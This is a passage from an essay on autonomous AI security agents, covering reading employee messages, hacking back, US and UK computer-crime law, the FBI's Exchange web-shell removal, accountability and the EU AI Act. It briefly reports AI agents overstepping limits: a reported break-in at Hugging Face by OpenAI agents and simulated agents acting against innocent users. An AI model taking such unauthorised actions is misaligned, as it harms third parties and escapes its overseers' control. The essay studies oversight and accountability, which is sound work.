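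Searching an employee's inbox can reveal private matters such as an illness, and that disclosure can't be undone. It also exposes messages from colleagues who aren't under suspicion. With agents, such searches take very little effort. Because most alerts are false, an agent that read someone's messages after each one would mostly be searching innocent people.

People who prefer to weigh each case can argue that a search may protect the suspect. Two messages from the sales director might clear an employee whose account the agent would otherwise lock. An agent that reports only whether the director asked for the records also exposes less than an analyst who reads the whole inbox, as long as the agent doesn't copy the other messages into its logs.

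Dotterrer and colleagues ask how much data agents should collect from the people who work alongside them, and what consent those people should give. European law offers a partial answer, although they write that existing regulation has none. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of a man whose employer had read his messages, because the Romanian courts hadn't properly examined whether the employer had warned him beforehand or could have used a less intrusive method. European law therefore already expects employers to consider both points before reading an employee's messages, although the case involved one employee and not an agent that could read everyone's messages every night.

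A workable rule would let the agent check download records, login times and locations by itself. It could read messages only after someone outside the SOC, such as the company's data protection officer, had approved a search of one account for a stated period. Messages to a doctor or lawyer could stay off limits altogether. Urgency rarely justifies skipping approval, because the agent can pause the download while it waits.

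### Entering the attacker's machine

An attacker is copying a company's customer database to a server abroad. The attacker's script contains the password for that server, so the agent could log in and delete the copy before anyone sells it.

An agent that traces stolen data to an outside machine knows where the data went, but not who owns the machine. The argument for weighing harms against benefits is most tempting in this case, because deleting the data would take seconds and might prevent a large loss, and the police won't act that quickly. However, the attacker may already have made a second copy, and deleting the first could destroy evidence. If the attacker works for a government, that government may treat the intrusion as an attack by the company's home country.

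The agent should never log in to, scan or alter an outside machine without its owner's permission. A flat prohibition seems right because the benefit of such actions is uncertain and much of the potential harm falls on other people. The agent can instead save the script as evidence and alert the police and the hosting company, which can suspend the server. Some hosting companies will take days to answer or won't answer at all, so under this rule victims will sometimes lose data that retaliation would have saved.

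### Can a rule express proportionality?

Weighing harms case by case is usually called proportionality, the principle that an action's harm must not be excessive compared with what it achieves. In the law of war, for example, commanders may not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The objection is that nobody can write proportionality down as a rule. No fixed formula can weigh, for example, the privacy of 40 employees against the safety of a customer database, and the answer changes with the circumstances. Dotterrer and colleagues add that the law of war relies on human reason, and ask how anyone can assure compliance if no human is reasoning about it. They list judging proportionality at high speed among the problems that current approaches don't address.

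A rule doesn't have to express the whole principle of proportionality, however. It can forbid what is excessive on any reasonable view, allow what is plainly harmless, and send everything else to a person. For example, a rule can forbid shutting down a hospital's server to stop spam, but a person should decide whether it is acceptable to read 40 people's messages to trace one leaked customer list.

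This reply works only if the agent can tell which kind of case it faces. As with the list of critical servers, the rule should depend on facts that ordinary software can check, such as who owns a machine or whether it is on the clinical list. Even then, some cases will seem clear when they aren't, like the laptop the surgeon borrowed. A hospital will also have many more doubtful cases than an office, and may have to pay more people to decide them.

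Dotterrer and colleagues also suggest that agents may avoid mistakes that people make under stress. They cite research, led by Hauptman, one of the four, suggesting that AI can sometimes follow the spirit of the law of war without a human in the loop. The point about stress is plausible when people are tired, but an agent that avoids their mistakes can still judge badly. In Barnes's simulated incidents, agents acted against innocent users.

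Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, recommend that policymakers set thresholds for how capable and trustworthy an agent must be, matched to the risk of the decisions it may make. They also want agents to log their decisions and reasons so that people can later check whether an action was lawful and proportionate. The log should include the milder steps that the agent considered, because an action is hard to defend if a milder one would have worked. Reviewing the log helps people correct the agent's rules, but it comes too late for anyone the action has already harmed.

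### The law on striking back

The law settles much of the dispute about whether victims may retaliate. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally enter a computer without authorisation and take information from it, or to deliberately damage one by sending it code or commands. The Act covers practically every computer connected to the internet. It exempts lawfully authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not retaliation by victims.

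Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 forbids unauthorised access to computers and unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair them. The maximum sentence rises to life imprisonment if such an act causes serious harm to people or creates a significant risk of it. Retaliating against a hospital's hijacked server could cause or risk such harm.

Under both laws, permission must come from whoever is entitled to control the machine. An attacker who hijacks the hospital's server can't give the laboratory permission to enter it, and being a victim doesn't give the laboratory permission either. If the server is abroad, entering it may also break that country's law. The table shows the usual legal position for the laboratory's agent, though details can change the answer.

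| Possible action | Where it takes effect | Usual legal position | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the attacker's connections | The laboratory's firewall | Lawful | Act alone |
| Give the attacker fake files to steal | The laboratory's network | Lawful | Act alone |
| Send the hospital evidence of the attack | The hospital's inbox | Lawful, with care over personal data | Ask |
| Log in to the hospital's server to investigate | The hospital's server | Unauthorised access | Never, unless the hospital agrees |
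| Delete the attacker's tools from the server | The hospital's server | Unauthorised access and probably damage | Never, unless the hospital agrees |
| Flood the server with traffic until it stops responding | The hospital's server | Unauthorised damage or impairment, even without a login | Never |

In 2015, Congress gave companies legal protection for defensive measures, but excluded measures that destroy or substantially harm other people's systems or enter them without permission.

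Some American politicians want the law to allow more defensive action. Bills in 2017 and 2019 would have protected certain victims who entered an attacker's computer after notifying the FBI, but Congress passed neither. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act. It would let the president commission private operators to act against cybercriminals outside the US under letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to seize enemy vessels. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

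Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't let an ordinary company's agent strike back on its own initiative. The company would need a commission, and the president would first have to decide that the target was involved in cybercrime. A commission also wouldn't protect the company from prosecution in the country where the target's server is located.

The White House's national cyber strategy of March 2026 proposed incentives for companies to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks. That could include lawful work, such as a hosting company closing a criminal's account. A strategy can't repeal a criminal statute, so Congress would still have to grant any right to enter other people's computers.

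### MonsterMind and false attribution

Governments can authorise retaliation that would be a crime for a company, but they face the same problem of finding the right target. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired about a program called MonsterMind. According to Wired, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), the software would constantly look for traffic patterns that indicate a foreign cyberattack and then strike back automatically.

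The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described the system as still "in the works." The public account comes from Snowden and doesn't establish that the NSA ever used the system.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and then, Snowden said, "we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital". The traffic may really have come from the hospital's machines while someone else controlled them, so better detection wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake. A system that retaliates automatically would also let an attacker choose whom the US strikes, which is a more dangerous version of provoking a false positive.

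Another story from the same interview suggests that human judgement isn't enough to make such operations safe. By Snowden's account, NSA hackers deliberately targeted a router in Syria, but broke it while trying to install spying software and couldn't repair it remotely. The Syrians were left trying to restore the country's internet.

### What a judge allowed the FBI to do

An FBI operation in April 2021 shows how a narrowly limited action can apply to many machines. Early that year, hackers used previously unknown flaws in Microsoft Exchange, email server software that companies run, to install web shells. A web shell is a small piece of code that lets someone control a server remotely. Microsoft published a fix on March 2, and many owners removed the shells, but hundreds remained in the US at the end of the month.

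A magistrate in Houston authorised the FBI to remove some of the web shells on Microsoft Exchange servers (The Washington Times, 2021). The FBI copied each web shell and then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. The command identified the shell by its unique file path so that the server would delete nothing else (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*, 2021).

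The operation removed only the remaining web shells of one early hacking group. The FBI didn't fix the flaws in Exchange or search for other malware that hackers might have installed through the shells, so an intruder could still have access to a server after its web shell was gone. An agent told to clean the servers would probably have gone further, and each extra deletion would have risked breaking somebody's email.

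TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stresses that the FBI acted without informing the servers' owners or getting their consent. The FBI tried to notify them afterwards by email, going through their internet providers if it couldn't find an address. The late notice is easier to defend than the lack of consent, since the owners had left the shells in place for weeks and some might never have answered.

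For its 2021 operation, the FBI relied on a 2016 change to court rules that lets one magistrate authorise remote searches of hacked computers across the country. Senator Ron Wyden and civil liberties groups had opposed the change, warning that a single judge could approve government hacking of thousands or even millions of computers, most of which would belong to victims. The operation fits that description, on a smaller scale. Its narrow limits address part of the criticism, but a later warrant could be broader, and the computers' owners aren't in court to argue against it.

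A company could copy the form of this authorisation for its own machines, naming the exact file, command and group of servers and leaving the agent no discretion to remove anything else. This approach suits a known threat that looks the same everywhere. It wouldn't have helped against an attack nobody had seen before, because the judge approved the deletion of known code weeks after the hackers had installed it.

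### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) explicitly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its rules don't cover the use of these capabilities in military cyber operations. For the weapons it does cover, the directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

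The exclusion dates from the first version of the directive. It means that the directive doesn't require a person's judgement, or a senior review, for a system like MonsterMind. But the exclusion doesn't authorise any cyber operations, and the law of war and other military rules still apply to them. Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) therefore goes a little too far in interpreting the exclusion as permitting less human control over systems that deploy malware and defensive tools.

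Extending the directive to cyber operations might change less than expected. It already waives senior review for some supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against fast attacks, provided they target equipment rather than people. A supervised military agent protecting its own network might qualify for a similar waiver, but one that struck back at machines abroad would be much harder to fit into that exception.

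The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, still lists cyberspace capabilities among the directive's exclusions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum on June 5 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version seems to have appeared by early December, so the exclusion probably still stands.

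## Who is responsible for an action nobody approved

Some people would want a person to approve an agent's actions even if that person never caught a mistake, because they want someone to be accountable. If an agent isolates a server and a patient's test result arrives too late, they argue, someone must answer for the harm, and only a person who chose the action can do so. A person must therefore choose each action. Chismon comes close to this argument in concluding that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. The same worry is one of the main objections to autonomous weapons.

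Few people would deny that someone must answer for the harm, but it is much less clear that this must be a person who chose the action. If answering means paying, it need not be, because employers often pay for harm that their staff caused and the employer never chose. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some kinds of legal responsibility, such as strict liability, require only fairly simple causal control. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A legislature could therefore make companies pay for any harm their agents cause, whether or not anyone approved the action.

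The argument is stronger if answering for an action means accepting blame for it, because it seems unfair to blame a SOC manager for something an agent did while the manager was asleep.

### Control without approval

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, think such blame can be fair. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, that a system must meet to stay under "meaningful human control", the kind that moral responsibility depends on. They developed the conditions for weapons but also apply them to driverless cars.

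Tracking means that the system responds to the reasons that matter to the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies failed to do this. It did well only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

An agent that recognises ransomware by how fast files are renamed has the same fault. It may be right every night until the company's first migration, which also renames files quickly. To test for tracking, the company has to ask whether the agent would isolate the server if the renaming were caused by ransomware and leave the server alone if it were caused by a migration.

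Tracing means that at least one person who helped design, deploy or run the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and knows that others may fairly blame them for those effects. That person needn't be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver who crashes may be unable to drive safely by then, but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving.

Similarly, a SOC manager who knew that the agent couldn't see the IT calendar and let it isolate servers anyway is to blame for the isolation at 2 a.m., even if the manager was asleep at the time. The manager doesn't need to have foreseen that particular case. Someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, and a manager who knows that one isolation in 50 hits a harmless laptop has accepted those mistakes without knowing which laptops will be affected.

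A person can be responsible for an action they didn't approve if they chose the rule behind it and understood what that rule might do. Approval doesn't guarantee that understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that a person in the loop may still lack control, for instance if they merely press a button when a light comes on.

They also describe a case in which nobody is in a position to answer for what a weapon does. Its programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with a security agent if the seller's engineers know that it ignores calendars and the SOC manager believes that it reads them. Telling the manager would fix this, but adding an analyst to approve each isolation wouldn't if the analyst held the same mistaken belief.

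Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, but they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its ability to follow the law, the risk of tampering and whether staff could switch it off in time.

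A SOC manager can more easily predict the effects of isolating a laptop than of isolating the server that handles everyone's logins, where few people know what would break. Language-model agents make prediction harder still, since even their makers can't list everything they might do. If nobody can foresee what a rule will lead to, nobody can take responsibility for its effects in advance. In that case, the accountability argument supports requiring approval from someone who knows the particular system, though not for every action.

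### The overseer who takes the blame

Requiring approval can also put the blame on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, the person nearest to the controls may absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system. But this moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business.

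One of the accidents was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant through it for more than two hours. The operators took much of the blame, although they were acting on what the panel showed.

An analyst who approves a security agent's actions depends on what the screen shows. Suppose the analyst has 48 seconds for each of 600 requests and approves isolating the payment server because the agent's summary mentions ransomware. The log records the analyst's approval, but not that the company understaffed the shift or that the agent's vendor left the evidence out of the summary. Reviewers tend to approve too readily, so this will happen to careful analysts too.

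The company and the seller both gain from this arrangement, so there is reason to be suspicious when either offers approval as proof of accountability. But some analysts are careless, and they should answer for approving a bad request if they had the evidence, twenty minutes to read it and the power to refuse. If any of these was missing, whoever designed the job should take the blame.

### Authority, duty and evidence in SecODD

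SecODD, the framework whose operating limits tell an agent where it may act, also includes a model of accountability. Kang and colleagues record four things for each party: its role, its authority, its duties and the evidence it must keep. They give three examples, here in plainer words:

| Party | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that uses the agent, through its SOC supervisor | Take back control, halt the agent, suspend its powers | Write the limits and keep track of changes to them, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overriding and undoing | Each version of the limits, response logs, records of drills and halts |
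| The seller | Send out urgent safety updates, warn when performance drifts, withdraw old playbooks | Test where the agent works safely, disclose known weaknesses, deliver updates on time | Model and policy versions, update records, results of simulated attacks and of trials in which the agent couldn't act |
| An outside firm that monitors the network | Report incidents, hold back actions that await approval | Monitor as the contract requires, preserve data, help investigators | Log of escalations, reports on its performance, incident statements |

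The table is useful because it lists each party's authority beside its duty. A company can therefore see, before signing a contract, whether any party must prevent something it has no power to prevent, which would put that party in Elish's crumple zone. However, the first row treats the company and its SOC supervisor as one party. If the board refuses to pay for night cover, the supervisor can't provide timely approval at night, and the table doesn't show which of them should be held responsible. It also has no row for the analyst who receives the page.

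A company that lets an agent take high-impact actions alone would also have to meet seven conditions to show that it took due care:

1. It has written down the agent's limits and forbidden actions, and kept each version.
2. It authorises high-impact actions in advance, and a person can review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have tried the agent within those limits.
4. Its logs reveal any tampering and cover inputs, model and policy versions, commands and overrides.
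5. It installs safety-critical updates by the seller's deadline.
6. It has several ways to override the agent, and rehearses overriding and undoing on a published schedule.
7. It reports incidents to an official registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

An agent that misses any one of the seven conditions fails the whole set. Kang and colleagues call the set a "safe harbor", a legal term for conditions that protect a company from liability, but they say it gives no automatic legal immunity. The set only organises the evidence that a court, regulator or insurer might want. Agents that take only reversible actions need fewer safeguards, and agents that only advise don't have to meet the conditions.

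The logging condition is the most valuable, because an investigator can't assign responsibility without it. If an agent's behaviour changed on Tuesday, the log should show whether the company edited a rule or the seller updated the model that day. The agent must not be able to rewrite the log. For high-impact agents, the paper recommends a one-way connection from the agent's systems to the log's storage.

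The paper also offers a score for how strongly an action counts against the company that used the agent:

L = α × (outside the limits) + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × (conditions broken)

The first and last brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. P_int is again the chance of a timely override, and the company or its regulator chooses the weights α, β and γ. With all three weights at 1, an action outside the limits that someone had a 90% chance of overriding in time scores 1.1 if the company met the seven conditions. The same action scores 2 if nobody could have overridden it in time.

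The score doesn't measure damage, so isolating one laptop can score as high as closing a hospital. It also rises when a seller's faulty update pushes the agent outside its limits, even if the company did nothing wrong. Kang and colleagues don't intend it as a formula for compensation. They leave the other parties' shares to a review of each party's records.

### Dividing the blame for the migration

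Nobody approved the isolation in SecODD's migration case because the agent was working in the reversible state. The paper's review of the outage faults three parties: the company for the missing schedule of changes, the supplier for not dealing with the agent's sensitivity to changes in its input data, and the infrastructure provider, such as a cloud company, for a weakness in delivering logs good enough to serve as evidence. The company's fault affects the score most, through the term for acting outside the limits. The agent loses the protection of the seven conditions for that playbook until someone fixes the problem.

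The finding against the infrastructure provider is hard to follow because the logs passed the same audit. A pass requires only 95% of the necessary records, so some may have been missing, but missing records didn't cause the outage. They would matter if the parties disputed what happened.

Kang and colleagues assign responsibility by finding the safeguard that failed and asking who was in a position to prevent or detect the failure, which is more practical than putting percentages on the three shares. Small changes to the facts can change the answer. If the company had connected the calendar and a seller's update had broken the connection, the seller would be mainly at fault. If an engineer had started the migration a day early without updating the calendar, the company's IT department would be at fault rather than its SOC. If the agent had paged an analyst who could see the calendar and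 had time to reconnect the server, the analyst would share the blame for however long the outage continued.

In each version, investigators can find someone to answer for an isolation that nobody chose at the time, but only because somebody had assigned the duties and kept the records beforehand. If a company skips this work and relies on an approval button, its log will name someone, but that person may not be the one responsible.

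### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output and stop it. These safeguards must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would help keep those people from being blamed for failures they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone".

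The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, such as by face recognition, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers evidently chose not to extend this requirement to other systems.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, which include hiring and parts of critical infrastructure. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the date is now August 2, 2028.

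Most security agents probably won't count as high-risk even then. The high-risk list covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But recital 55, part of the Act's introduction, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, though recitals only guide courts in interpreting the law and don't bind them. An agent that also runs a water company's pumps may fall under the rules. So may one that evaluates how employees behave at work, because the list includes some monitoring of staff.

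Someone harmed by an agent may get more help from the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after December 9, 2026 and treat software as a product. An injured patient could claim compensation from the maker of a defective agent without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under these rules, so a shop whose payments stopped would have to rely on its contract with the seller or on ordinary national law.

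California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

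Both place responsibility on the developer of the model, who often neither sells the security agent nor uses it. If a laboratory's agent wrongly cut off a hospital, the draft might let the hospital claim compensation from the model's developer. It would still matter whether the model had misjudged the evidence or the laboratory had set the wrong limits.

### Cyber Shield

Responsibility gets harder to trace when many organisations' agents work together, as the NCSC plans for Cyber Shield. The design pairs "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them. Muncaster (2026), in *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, lists six things the system needs:

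- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that can run national operations and communicate securely with one another
- agents that find weaknesses and deal with them
- real-time sharing of intelligence between organisations
- automated scanning of important British networks
- automated nationwide measures, such as blocking known malicious sites

Scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair of weaknesses doesn't, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

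The NCSC promises that owners will keep control of their agents. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* reports that system owners would authorise the AI to make significant changes in real time. But Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* describes agents that work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators, and that run national operations either on behalf of the UK or under the authority of individual organisations. If a regulator can set the parameters, or an agent can act for the country instead of its owner, the owner has less control than promised. The plans don't specify whose parameters apply when they conflict.

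The timetable is vague too. In May, The Independent's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system* (2026) reported a hope that the system would be running within five years. The NCSC's July plan was to test, iterate and scale, starting with government and critical sectors, but The Record notes that it gave no dates. The project's £60 million includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money also pays for early work on a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out new products under a regulator's supervision. Stan's *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (2026) points out that the Treasury didn't say when the tools would enter service or how far they would act without human oversight.

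The specialists quoted by Computer Weekly mostly welcome the idea but doubt that organisations are ready for it. Michael Adjej of Illumio expects old equipment and slow patching to keep defence from reaching machine speed, and warns that the system could amplify existing weaknesses unless someone settles how to manage identities, data quality and governance. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says that many break-ins result from weak passwords and bad configuration rather than flaws an AI agent would flag. Pete Luban of AttackIQ thinks the biggest challenge will be getting government and companies to share intelligence that others can trust and act on. All three work for security companies that may gain or lose business from a national system, but their doubts are consistent with the "significant delivery challenges" that the NCSC itself acknowledges.

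The government has also begun to prepare for failures. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to incidents involving AI agents and on how organisations could report near misses. For a security agent, a near miss might be a mistaken isolation that an analyst reversed before anyone noticed. If organisations reported these, others could correct the same fault before it caused an outage.

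### When a warning conflicts with the owner's rules

Suppose a power company's agent discovers that attackers are using a flaw in a remote-access program. It warns the other agents in the network and recommends isolating every server that runs the program and has contacted a certain address. A water company has a server that meets both conditions, but that server adjusts the pumps. The company's rules forbid its agent to isolate the server without the duty engineer's approval, and the engineer isn't answering.

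The two companies may disagree even if both judge the evidence correctly. Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers have reached the server. Isolating it would cost the water company £400,000, because crews would have to run the pumps by hand. If the attack is real and the server stays connected, the water company would lose £500,000, and the attackers would use its network to do £3 million of damage to other companies.

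| | Expected loss if the server stays connected | Cost of isolating it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the water company alone | £150,000 | £400,000 | Leave it connected |
| For all the companies together | £1,050,000 | £400,000 | Isolate it |

The best argument for letting a national agent override the owner's rule is that the rule, though reasonable for the owner, leaves other companies with most of the risk. But an agent outside the water company probably doesn't know what the pumps do or whether crews are available, so its estimate of £400,000 could be far too low. If it isolated the server and a town lost its water, neither the engineer nor the power company would have chosen that, and the water company could fairly refuse to take responsibility.

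Each of the other companies can reduce its risk by blocking traffic from the water company at its own firewall, except for connections it needs. If this cut their possible damage from £3 million to £300,000, the expected loss from leaving the server connected would fall to £240,000, and isolating it would no longer be worth the cost, even for all the companies together. Meanwhile, the water company's agent can block the suspicious address, if the pumps don't need it, and keep calling people until someone answers.

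The owner's agent should therefore treat a warning as evidence, not as an order. If the government wants the power to order a system isolated in an emergency, the law should name the official who can give the order and who would then be responsible for the isolation, require that official to consult the system's operator, and specify who pays if the order turns out to be wrong.

The power company is also responsible for its warning, but SecODD's examples include no row for a party that supplies intelligence to its neighbours. Its duty could be to state the evidence and how certain it is, and to withdraw the warning promptly if it was wrong. A record of who received the warning and what they did would show whether it had met this duty. Without that record, the company could mistake a repeat of its own error for confirmation. For example, the water company's agent might flag its server only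 because of the power company's warning, and the power company's agent might then count that flag as a second sign of attack, even though there is no new evidence. Each shared alert should show where its evidence originally came from, so that one mistake repeated by 40 agents isn't counted as 40 separate sightings.
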